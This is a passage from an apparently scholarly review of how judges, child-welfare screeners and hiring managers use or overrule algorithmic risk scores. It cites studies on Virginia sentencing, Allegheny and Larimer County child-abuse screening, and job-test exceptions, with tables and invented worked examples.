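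The result was disappointing partly because the tool wasn't very accurate. Its AUC was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a more complex model with many more inputs reached only 0.59. Non-violent offenders with similar charges are hard to tell apart.

The other reason is that judges often disregarded the recommendation. They diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and 16% of the rest. Among defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to avoid jail or prison. This was true on both sides of the cutoff, so judges spared many young people whom the tool had rated as higher-risk.

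The appendix also compares sentence lengths for defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. The percentages below are converted from its estimates, each of which is more than twice its standard error.

| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
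| Black | 13% longer |

Judges may not have made all of these choices, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence.

### Different information and different goals

A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score might have information about him that the tool lacks, but his age isn't an example, because the tool already uses it. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. His youth raises his score, but the judge may treat it as a reason for leniency. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, gives the example of a 19-year-old woman whose friends drew her into stealing a car. Her age suggests that she is less to blame, and it also predicts that she will offend again. A judge who sees only the label "high risk" may not realise that youth is part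 of the reason for it.

Stevenson and Doleac also looked for signs that judges were using better information about risk. They built a second risk score with more detail about criminal history, but it didn't help explain when judges departed from the official one. This makes it unlikely that judges were correcting the tool with other facts on file. They may still have used information that nobody recorded, such as an employer's promise to take the defendant back.

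A simple rule, invented here for illustration, shows how information and goals enter a decision separately. Suppose a judge sends someone to prison if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that he will reoffend if he stays free, H is the harm that prison would prevent if he would otherwise have reoffended, and C is everything that counts against imprisoning him. Let H be 100 and C be 25, so the judge imprisons anyone with a risk above 25%. The tool puts a young man's risk at 30%.

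One judge learns that he has just started drug treatment and lowers her estimate to 20%, so he goes free. She has information that the tool lacks, and a tool that included the treatment would have reached the same answer. Another judge accepts the 30% but thinks that prison is a harsher and less deserved punishment for a 19-year-old than for a 40-year-old. She therefore sets C at 40, and he also goes free. She has a different goal, and a better forecast would not supply her value of C. The forecast still matters to her, because she would imprison him if his risk were 50%. Some theories of punishment would limit its role further by forbidding any sentence harsher than the offender deserves, however high his risk.

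Judges may be lenient to young defendants because they don't realise how often young people reoffend. If so, a risk score should correct the mistake. Stevenson and Doleac examined the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the score's cutoff, and found that they too were much more lenient to young defendants than the tool recommended. These judges were willing to use the score, so ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation. The long tradition of separate courts and lighter sentences for young offenders is further evidence that judges have a goal other than reducing risk. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the pattern only "suggestive of alternative objectives".

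The researchers warn that the same reluctance to lock up young people could make bail judges look worse at prediction than they are. This defence is weaker for bail than for sentencing, because the only legal goal at bail may be to prevent pretrial misconduct. The mid-Atlantic results also held among defendants of similar age.

Judges who have the discretion to show mercy to a teenager can also base sentences on bad reasons. Virginia introduced another tool, for sex offences, that could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone who wouldn't have. Low scores may have protected judges from blame for passing shorter sentences that they already thought were right. If so, some earlier sentences had been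 longer to protect the judge's career. Black defendants also got longer sentences than others with the same score, which no accepted aim of punishment explains.

### The argument that only a human can do individual justice

Loomis's complaint about group data has a more general form. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, meaning the assessment of each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. The argument can be set out in five steps:

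1. Justice sometimes requires a decision on the merits of the individual case, without generalising from other cases.
2. A predictive algorithm works only by generalising from other cases.
3. So a predictive algorithm cannot make that kind of decision.
4. A human being can.
5. So where justice requires that kind of decision, a human has to make it.

Few people would dispute the second step for a tool like COMPAS, whose manual describes risk assessment as predicting how groups behave. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly argues that predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in populations, while the law has claimed to evaluate the person carefully. The conclusion has also begun to influence the law. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) finds support for such a right in European data-protection law and American criminal justice, although no jurisdiction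 has defined it precisely.

The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because human judgment generalises too. The judge who ruled out probation for Loomis relied on his record under supervision, and a bad record is a reason to refuse probation only because people with bad records tend to fail again. Leniency towards the young also rests on a generalisation, since some 19-year-olds are more mature than some 30-year-olds. A judge who took the first step literally would have to ignore everything she had learned from earlier cases, including what a normal sentence is, so she could hardly treat like cases alike.

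A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that judges generalise but, unlike a fixed formula, can also ask whether a generalisation holds for the person in front of them, listen to the answer and respond to a fact that nobody thought to list in advance. This is much more plausible, but it describes what judges are able to do, and the mid-Atlantic city's brief bail hearings show that a hurried judge may not do it. The weaker claim also makes it less obvious that the decision-maker must be human, because software that could question a defendant and respond to unexpected answers would have some of the same abilities.

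Another reply is that algorithms do use groups, but the groups can be very small. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people convicted of theft are convicted again within three years. Of the 100 who are under 23, 40 are convicted again, and of the 20 people under 23 who also have a steady job, four are. When a model adds age and then employment, its estimate for a young man with a steady job goes from 30% to 40% and then to 20%. The last estimate is based on only 20 cases, but it reflects more about him than the first. Assessments can be more or less individual, and one from a model with many features may be more individual than one from a judge who goes by age and previous convictions.

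But all three figures estimate only how likely he is to be convicted again. However many features the model has, its estimate won't show how much he is to blame for the theft or whether he deserves mercy. This reply therefore weakens Loomis's objection to group data but not the one about purpose. The stronger case for human judgment is that somebody would have to decide what a sentence is for and how much each aim should count even if every forecast were perfect.

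### A defendant who is the only carer of a child

Suppose a 24-year-old woman is convicted of larceny in Virginia in 2003. She lives alone with her four-year-old son and has no job because she looks after him. Her age adds 13 points to her risk score, and being unemployed and unmarried also affects it. (Virginia later dropped such social and economic items.) Some of the circumstances that would make her imprisonment hard on her son may therefore make the tool less likely to recommend an alternative to prison.

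The sentencing commission could have added a feature for sole carers. If sole carers in the data reoffended slightly less often than others, her estimated risk might fall from 30% to 28%, still above the invented rule's 25% threshold. If they reoffended slightly more often, perhaps because they are short of money, the feature would raise her estimated risk. Either way, the model would be more accurate but would still leave out the harm to the boy, because that harm belongs in the rule's C and the feature changes only p.

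A judge who spares her for her son's sake is also generalising, from a belief that small children suffer when they lose their only parent. That is fine if the judge checks that the belief applies to the case, but the Virginia evidence does not show that judges do. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may be more lenient to women because they are reluctant to separate mothers from their children. However, their analysis compares women with men, not parents with non-parents. If judges treat being a woman as a sign of being a carer, a childless woman benefits and a father raising a child alone does not.

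In an earlier Wisconsin case, which Bradley discusses in the Loomis opinion, a trial judge criticised a defendant named Harris for being unemployed while his child's mother worked. Harris objected that the court was punishing him for being a stay-at-home father. The state supreme court found from the record that he was not his daughter's main carer. Checking such details keeps a judge from showing mercy because of a false claim, or from unfairly dismissing a true one on the assumption that fathers don't look after children.

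More features could help with some of this. A model might use the boy's age and whether he has relatives nearby to predict how likely he is to end up in foster care, which a judge might well want to know. The judge would still have to decide how much his welfare should reduce his mother's sentence. Suppose she committed the theft with a friend who has an identical record but no children. Sending only the friend to prison protects the boy but punishes two equally guilty people differently, and people who agree on every forecast can disagree about whether that is fair.

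A legislature could decide in advance to take, for example, a third off the sentence of any sole carer, and software could then apply the reduction. People would still make the moral choice, but before they knew the case. A mother whose parents live next door and would gladly take the boy would get the same reduction as one who has nobody. So would a mother who took her son along to distract the shop staff. A judge at the hearing can treat these women differently if she asks who would look after the child.

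## Child-welfare screening: the caller's allegation and the risk score

Staff at a child-abuse hotline decide whether to send an investigator to a family they have usually never met, based on what a teacher, doctor or neighbour tells them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has given its hotline staff a risk score since August 2016 and has let outside researchers study how they use it.

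### From a call to a score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide whether to investigate a report. State law already requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. The rest made up about three-quarters of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). (DHS is the county's Department of Human Services.)

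*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a call screener usually gathers information about the family, assesses the risk and the child's safety, and recommends whether to investigate. The screener runs the tool only after making this recommendation, then passes the report and the score to a supervisor. The supervisor decides whether to investigate, and the investigator never sees the score.

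*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the model, which predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. The model uses records of child-welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, mental-health and addiction services, and births. Scores run from 1 to 20, each covering 5% of children, and staff see the highest score of any child in the report. About 55% of the children who scored 20 were later removed, and the model's AUC was 0.76. The first version, in use until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and staff saw the higher of the two scores.

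The developers had 82,211 records of reported children, but built the model from the 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated. This is another case of selective labels, because earlier screeners had chosen those children for investigation partly based on what callers told them.

Supervisors can override the default that the score sets, and Allegheny County DHS (2024) reports that they regularly do. By 2024, the default was to investigate if the score was 18 or more and the household had a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score was 12 or less and the household had no child under seven. Under the first version, the county called its top category "mandatory", yet supervisors sent investigators in only 61% of those cases.

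### What the score leaves out of the call

The county deliberately left the allegation out of the first version of the score because it thought that the model was best at assessing long-term risk and that the screener could weigh the allegation separately. The county added allegations to the second version because screeners asked for them and had more confidence in a score that included them.

Even the second version of the model receives very little of what the caller says. It has 14 yes-or-no features for the type of allegation, such as neglect, physical maltreatment, truancy or a carer's substance abuse. It also uses basic facts about the report, including people's ages, the number of alleged perpetrators and whether the call came in the morning. One caller might say that a six-year-old came to school without a coat, and another that a six-year-old spends every night alone. If the screener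 files both under neglect, the allegation features are the same.

The published features do not include how serious the alleged harm is, whether the caller saw it or heard about it secondhand, or whether the caller has a reason to lie. A screener may realise, for example, that the caller is a father in a custody dispute with the child's mother. The developers dropped the prediction of repeat reports partly because high scores could reflect such disputes. Screeners also complained that the score could not reflect a family's improvement with help. The county had introduced a third version by July 2019, so the current inputs may differ. Models that use case notes could also capture more of the call.

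The allegation can also mislead screeners. Before they had the tool, they relied heavily on the allegation, and they sent investigators to 48% of the lowest-risk cases while screening out one in four of the highest-risk ones. In late 2017, short-staffed screeners went back to sorting calls by how serious they sounded. A week or two later, some of the calls they had put aside as not serious turned out to have high risk scores.

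### A fault that produced wrong scores

For part of its first 17 months, the tool showed staff some wrong scores because of a software fault. The software returned zeros for some features, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether staff followed the score when it was wrong.

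The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the county began using the tool. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports without a score, and reports about families already under investigation. Most of the scores staff saw were correct or nearly correct, but enough were wrong to allow a comparison.

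| Cases after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All cases with a "mandatory" flag on screen | 66% |
| Cases with a "mandatory" flag by mistake | 57% |

If staff had followed the screen, the first two rows would have been the same. Among cases that should have had a "mandatory" flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the top band. Caution may explain this, since an unnecessary visit probably seems less serious than leaving a child in danger.

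Staff had been giving the tool some weight. After it was introduced, the share of cases qualifying for the "mandatory" flag that were investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several things that could have protected staff from the errors. Staff had heard the call, could open the original records, where the earlier reports still appeared, and had learned to make these decisions without a score. Some staff may never have noticed an error, because screeners made their own recommendation before running the tool. But in a county survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did.

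This is good evidence that people can catch a software fault, but weaker evidence that the call contains information missing from the records. The corrected score was calculated from recorded facts and left out the allegation, so a screener who read the file carefully and ignored the call could have produced the same pattern. Some recalculated scores also reflected changes to the case after the call, such as a new alleged perpetrator, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

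The referrals that staff chose to investigate despite mistakenly low scores seemed to need attention. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the others.

New staff may be less able to correct wrong scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less-experienced workers in child-abuse screening followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions before the tool existed. If that difference comes from training, fewer wrong scores could be corrected as the senior staff leave.

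### How screeners use the call

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched screeners at work and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to the county's 2024 review, they found that screeners used details of the allegation to build a causal story about the family, then decided from that story whether to rely on the score or overrule it. For example, a screener might learn that a mother has started leaving her children alone because their grandmother, who used to look after them, has gone into hospital. The family's records may show little cause for concern, but the story explains why the children are at risk this week.

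Screeners found it hard to combine the score with such a story because they did not know what was in the score. Some ran the tool again with slightly different details to see what changed. Their uncertainty conflicts with the county's earlier survey, in which 89% said they understood the data sources, although people may know which databases a tool uses without knowing how much each fact counts. Screeners who don't know what the score includes could easily count a parent's time in jail twice, as the probation officers did with criminal history.

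The county's figures for December 2016 to November 2018 give some idea of how well staff chose among families with similar scores.

| | No score | Low | Medium | High | "Mandatory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that staff investigated | 23% | 31% | 42% | 47% | 61% |
| Investigations that led to services | 29% | 35% | 37% | 41% | 45% |

Low-scoring families whom staff chose to investigate were nearly as likely to receive services as those in much higher categories. Staff may have used information from the call to find the low-scoring families who needed help, or the score may have been a poor guide to which families needed services. It is impossible to tell from these figures, because the county did not investigate the other 69% of low-scoring reports. Investigators also knew about the allegation and worked for the same agency as the screeners, so they may have shared the screeners'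 mistakes.

### Racial gaps with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions between August 2016 and July 2018 with the decisions that would have followed from the score alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under staff decisions and would have been 20 points under the score alone. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises a later analysis, in which using the score alone would have led to investigations of 68% of Black children and 50% of white children.

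The score does not use race, but it uses facts correlated with race, such as jail records. Cheng and colleagues found in interviews that staff looked at the whole case and adjusted for what they saw as the score's limitations. One worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A worker who discounts old jail records for everyone will narrow the racial gap without considering race.

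The tool also seems to have narrowed a gap in the staff's own decisions. The 2024 county review cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues that compared reports from before and after the tool was introduced, using reports the tool did not affect as a control. Among the highest-scoring children, the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. This result is compatible with the 20-point gap because the study compares Black and white children with similar scores, while the 20-point gap arises largely because Black children tend to have higher scores.

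A smaller gap is not necessarily better. If children in one group are more often in danger, equal rates of investigation would leave some of them without help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that the score predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than staff did, but they argue that staff were pursuing a different goal.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies randomly assigned families to decisions made with or without the score. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills did so in Larimer County, Colorado, and report the results in *Better Together* (2026), which has the same title as the recruitment study mentioned earlier.

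In Larimer County, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to go through new reports. One member typically looks up records, and the team investigates about 30% of families. In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, teams could consult a risk score for a random set of families and had only the usual information for the rest. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, as in Allegheny County. It used only past child-welfare records that the workers could already see, so it gave them no new facts. Teams could ignore the score but consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

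To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the families to statewide hospital records. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% reduction, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An index of harm that included signs of abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change on average, but the benefit was concentrated among the children at greatest risk of serious harm. The county did not carry out more investigations overall.

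The teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The improvement must therefore have come from how they used their other information rather than from following the score.

To look for an explanation, Grimon and Mills used a language-processing method to compare the notes that teams in the two groups wrote during their discussions. Teams with the score seemed to focus more on things it did not cover, such as who was living in the home and how the family's circumstances had changed. The gains were greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider the current allegation in light of that history.

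This explanation fits the results but is harder to establish than the fall in injuries, because notes don't record everything a team considered. A team with a summary of the family's history on the screen might write less about that history even if it thought about it just as much.

The trial showed that workers with the score did better than workers without it. To demonstrate complementarity, they must also do better than the score alone, but no group of families had decisions made that way, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated how the score alone would have performed and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better. These workers had a clear idea of what the score was based on, unlike the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed, and this may have helped them avoid counting the same facts twice.

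*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) reports another randomised trial, in which staff did move towards the score. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Some of that fall may have occurred because more children were no longer living with their parents, so hospital records are a better test of whether children were safer.

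### Removal from home and present danger

Nobody can observe all child abuse, so the developers of these tools chose a recorded outcome, removal from home, as a proxy for it. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. But a child can suffer harm without being removed, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

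One objection is that a model trained on removals partly predicts what officials do, just as a score trained on arrests partly predicts police activity. The county replies that a judge decides on removal after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency. That answers the objection only in part, because the agency still chooses which families to investigate and which cases to bring to court.

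Vaithianathan and colleagues accepted that the concern was valid and tested the score against records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. The table compares children in high-risk reports with other reported children. An odds ratio of 1 means the two groups were equally likely to have a given kind of hospital visit after the report, and a higher ratio means the high-risk group was more likely to have one.

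| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score was related to real injuries, so it predicts more than official behaviour. But it was a weaker guide for Black children, so staff have some reason to be cautious about high scores in that group. The researchers included cancer as a check, because the risk of abuse should not predict it. Across all children, the score's link with cancer could be due to chance, but among children who were not Black it was statistically significant and about as strong as the link with abusive injury. Some of the other correlations may therefore partly reflect something besides maltreatment, such as how often families use that hospital.

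Screeners must decide whether a child is in danger now and whether a visit would help, and they could not settle either question with even a perfect forecast of removal. In a study by Chouldechova and colleagues, cited in the 2024 county review, screeners rated each case for risk and for the severity of the safety threat, each on a scale of 1 to 3. Their decisions matched the product of the two ratings more closely than they matched the tool's score.

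The risk score and the screener's decision can both be right, even when they conflict. The county explains many overrides by saying that staff often screen out teenagers with high scores because the allegation doesn't seem to them to involve abuse or neglect. Suppose a school reports that a 15-year-old with a long history with child-welfare services has stopped attending. His risk score is 19, and judging by the hospital data, teenagers like him do face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The screener decides that nobody at home is hurting him and that an investigation would do little good. He may well need another kind of help, and the county has considered how to direct such teenagers to other services.

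A toddler whose family has hardly any records may have a low predicted chance of removal within two years, even when a neighbour has just reported that the child is alone in the flat. The screener can send someone that day without disputing the forecast.

Grimon and Mills make a related distinction between how much risk a child faces and how much an investigation would reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one child has a 30% chance of serious harm and an investigation would lower it only to 28%, because the family already has a caseworker and every available service. Another child has a 12% chance, which an investigation would lower to 4%. A county with one free investigator should send her to the second child, even though a perfectly accurate risk score would rank the first one higher. Grimon and Mills think workers in Larimer County may have been judging cases this way, which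 would explain why children were safer even though the teams did not investigate more high-scoring families.

Different aims do not justify every override, because a screener who thinks a child is safe for now is also making a prediction, which the county can check over a shorter period. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) measured the share of screened-out children who had no new report within 60 days. That share may have fallen slightly after the county introduced the tool, mostly among children aged four to six, for whom the county had also changed its rules on home visits.

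This result covers all children staff screened out, including those with low scores. A closer test would take children with the same high score and compare hospital visits in the following weeks for those whom supervisors screened out and those they investigated. Even then, the investigator's visit might have prevented some injuries, just as closer supervision may have prevented some arrests in the probation studies.

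## Hiring: overruling a job test, and what an interview adds

Employers almost never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, but they know how long each hire stayed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) used records from 15 firms to study whether managers found better workers when they overruled a job test. The managers also had résumés and interviews. If these contained useful information that the test missed, overruling it should have led to better hires.

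### A job test with three colours

The firms were all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the exact job, but it resembled data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests, and each worker did essentially one task alone. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, the median stay was 99 days, and one in six stayed only about a month. These short stays were expensive because the firms paid new staff during training, which lasted from a week or two to a couple of months or more.

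The test was an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, reasoning and how the applicant would handle situations at work. The company that sold it had looked for the questions that best predicted how earlier workers performed. Its algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Human-resources managers saw the colour alongside everything else they knew about the applicant. Their firms encouraged them to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

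Locations started using the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare the change in tenure (how long new hires stayed) at locations that had started testing with the change at locations that had not. In the detailed results in the 2017 working paper, testing lengthened tenure by just over 25% and raised the share of hires who stayed for at least a year by 7.5 percentage points. These firms had chosen to buy the test, so the average employer might gain less.

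The test therefore gave managers information they had lacked or failed to use. But this result compares managers with and without the test, so it does not show whether the firms would have gained even more by strictly following the test's colour ratings.

### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call an override an "exception". A manager makes one by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They counted exceptions in each applicant pool, meaning everyone a manager was considering for jobs at one location in one month.

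A simple count would be misleading, because a manager with only green applicants cannot make any exceptions, while one with hundreds of applicants of all colours can make thousands. So the researchers divided the count by the largest number the manager could have made:

exception rate = [Yₕ × Gₙ + Rₕ × (Gₙ + Yₙ)] ÷ largest possible number of exceptions

G, Y and R are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants. The subscript h marks those the manager hired, and n marks those she did not.

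Suppose a manager has five green applicants, three yellow and two red, and must hire four. She would make the most exceptions by hiring both reds and two yellows. She would be hiring each red ahead of five greens and the remaining yellow, and each yellow ahead of five greens, for a total of 2 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 22 exceptions.

| Whom the manager hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 green | 0 | 0% |
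| 3 green, 1 yellow | 2 | 9% |
| 2 green, 1 yellow, 1 red | 8 | 36% |
| 2 yellow, 2 red | 22 | 100% |

In the real data, which covered 445 managers and nearly 3,700 applicant pools, the average exception rate was 22%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across managers.

### What exceptions reveal about private information

A manager might make many exceptions because she learns a lot from interviews, or because she favours a certain kind of applicant. Hoffman and colleagues built a model that includes both reasons. In the model, a manager values an applicant at

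U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, and b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a confident manner that she mistakes for ability. The number k, between 0 and 1, is how much b sways her. She can see b clearly, but she can only estimate a roughly from her private information.

A manager will make more exceptions if she has a higher *k* or a sharper view of *a*, but her hires will be worse in the first case and better in the second. The researchers couldn't tell the two cases apart from the exception rate alone, so they looked at whether people hired by managers with high rates stayed for more or less time.

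Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, those who overruled the test more often hired people who stayed for less time. An overruling rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter tenure. The researchers calculate that a firm whose managers rarely overruled the test (the 10th percentile) would keep its hires about 15% longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th percentile).

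Testing also lengthened tenure less at locations where managers made more exceptions. The gain was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but the estimates imply a gain of only about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation above the average.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes, and "not only because they have superior private information". This conclusion is compatible with some managers having useful information. Like the New York bail judges, they may have learned valuable things but lost the benefit by also acting on poor impressions.

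The result doesn't prove that the best number of exceptions is zero, either. Suppose, with invented figures, that hires stay for 100 days on average when a manager makes no exceptions, 110 days at a rate of 10%, 95 days at 25% and 85 days at 40%. In a study where most managers had rates between 15% and 35%, more exceptions would go with shorter tenure, even though a few well-chosen exceptions helped. The real evidence against frequent overruling is stronger than the evidence against occasional overruling.

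No one randomly assigned managers more or less freedom either, so those who made many exceptions may have differed from their colleagues in other ways that affected how long people stayed.

### Applicants the managers passed over

The firms had no tenure figures for applicants they never hired, which is the selective labels problem. But managers sometimes passed over an applicant one month and hired them later. Hoffman and colleagues used these cases to check individual exceptions by comparing people from the same pool.

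Green applicants who were passed over and hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for red applicants. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than that applicant, and yellows about 12% longer. If managers had good reasons to prefer the red applicants, those reasons did not show up in how long the applicants stayed.

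This method captures some of the missing outcomes, but most applicants who are passed over are never hired. Suppose a manager passes over 20 green applicants in March to hire a yellow one, then in April hires the three green applicants who interviewed best. Those three may do better than the yellow hire, while the other 17 might have done worse. If so, she was right to prefer the yellow applicant to a typical green one, but the firm's records would suggest she was wrong.

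The firms' records also omit job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer, the manager may have to hire a yellow one, which the formula counts as an exception. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as people hired. These pools accounted for 84% of hires, and the result was the same.

### Tenure and performance

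Length of stay is an incomplete measure of a good hire. A slow worker may stay for two years because nobody else will employ him. And a manager who hires a red applicant because he seems unusually quick might be right, even if the applicant leaves after three months for a better job.

This objection has some support, because the test's colours predicted how long people stayed but not how fast they worked. Green, yellow and red hires had about the same output per hour, such as calls handled or tests marked.

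Hoffman and colleagues had output figures for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, about a quarter of all hires. These workers averaged 8.4 tasks an hour (standard deviation 4.7). Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour (standard error 0.095). The true difference could easily be zero, but the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about 0.08 tasks. This gives no sign that managers were giving up tenure to get faster workers.

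This answers the objection for speed, but not for accuracy or how a worker treats customers, and only in a job where people work alone and repeat one task. The researchers also expect managers' judgement to be worth more in skilled jobs. They cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that reviewers of scientific proposals added information about quality that was missing from CVs and other measurable facts. The managers in the 15 firms generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn which of their impressions were wrong.

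### What people make of an unstructured interview

Managers get much of what they think they know about an applicant from interviews. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, every applicant answers much the same questions, and the interviewer usually scores the answers on a fixed scale.

In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson ran three studies on why people trust unstructured interviews and what goes wrong in them. Participants predicted college students' grades for a semester. According to Scientific American, those who interviewed a student and saw the student's previous grades predicted less accurately than those who saw only the grades.

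The researchers explain this partly by dilution, in which irrelevant details weaken the effect of a useful fact. Someone who knows only that a student has excellent grades will predict more excellent grades. If the student then mentions a part-time job, a dislike of early mornings and a love of chess in conversation, the same person may predict grades closer to average, although none of these details is as informative as the student's past grades.

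The other part of the explanation is sensemaking, Dana and colleagues' term for people's ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent story. They tested it with interviews in which the answers were random and could reveal nothing about the student, and interviewers still formed confident impressions. People who only watched a random interview were nearly as prone to this as those who conducted one, so the effort of running the conversation isn't the only cause. In the third study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none. Dana and colleagues recommend against using unstructured interviews at all for screening decisions.

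These experiments concerned grades, and past grades are an unusually good guide to future ones. Employers rarely have such a strong predictor, so an interview could help them more. Kausel and colleagues studied a situation closer to real hiring. They asked hiring managers to choose the better of two candidates, using profiles based on actual airline employees. All the managers saw test scores for intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw interview scores. The researchers concluded that information from unstructured interviews can make hiring decisions worse.

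### Structured interviews and the weight of a score

Interviews are much more informative when they are structured. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of studies. They estimated the correlation between interview ratings and job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the better-rated of two applicants would be the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one.

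The standard estimates used to be higher, at 0.51 and 0.38, partly because of how researchers dealt with selective labels. Interview ratings vary less among the people an employer hires than among all applicants, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Earlier researchers adjusted it upwards to correct for this, but Sackett and colleagues argued that many of these adjustments were too large.

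Even the lower figure of 0.19 means that unstructured interviews contain some information about who will do well. An informative interview can still make a prediction worse if the interviewer gives it too much weight, so this figure need not contradict Dana and colleagues. Suppose a job test correlates at 0.40 with performance, an unstructured interview correlates at 0.19, and the two scores are unrelated.

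| How the employer uses the scores | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Interview only | 0.19 |
| Both, with twice as much weight on the interview | 0.35 |
| Test only | 0.40 |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.42 |
| Both, with twice as much weight on the test | 0.44 |

The interview helps a little when it has half the weight of the test, but the employer would do better without it when it has twice the test's weight. A real interviewer may also change the weights from one applicant to the next, which adds noise.

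*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared fixed formulas with experts who combined the information in their heads. The outcomes included supervisors' ratings, promotions, results in training and students' grades. The experts consistently predicted less accurately than the formulas, even when they knew the job and the organisation well. For job performance, using a formula improved prediction by more than 50%, according to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News. That would raise a correlation of 0.20 to over 0.30.

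The formula did better than experts who knew the organisation, even though they had information it lacked. But a formula can include an interviewer's ratings as an input. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against letting interviewers decide how much their impressions should count, but not necessarily against asking for them.

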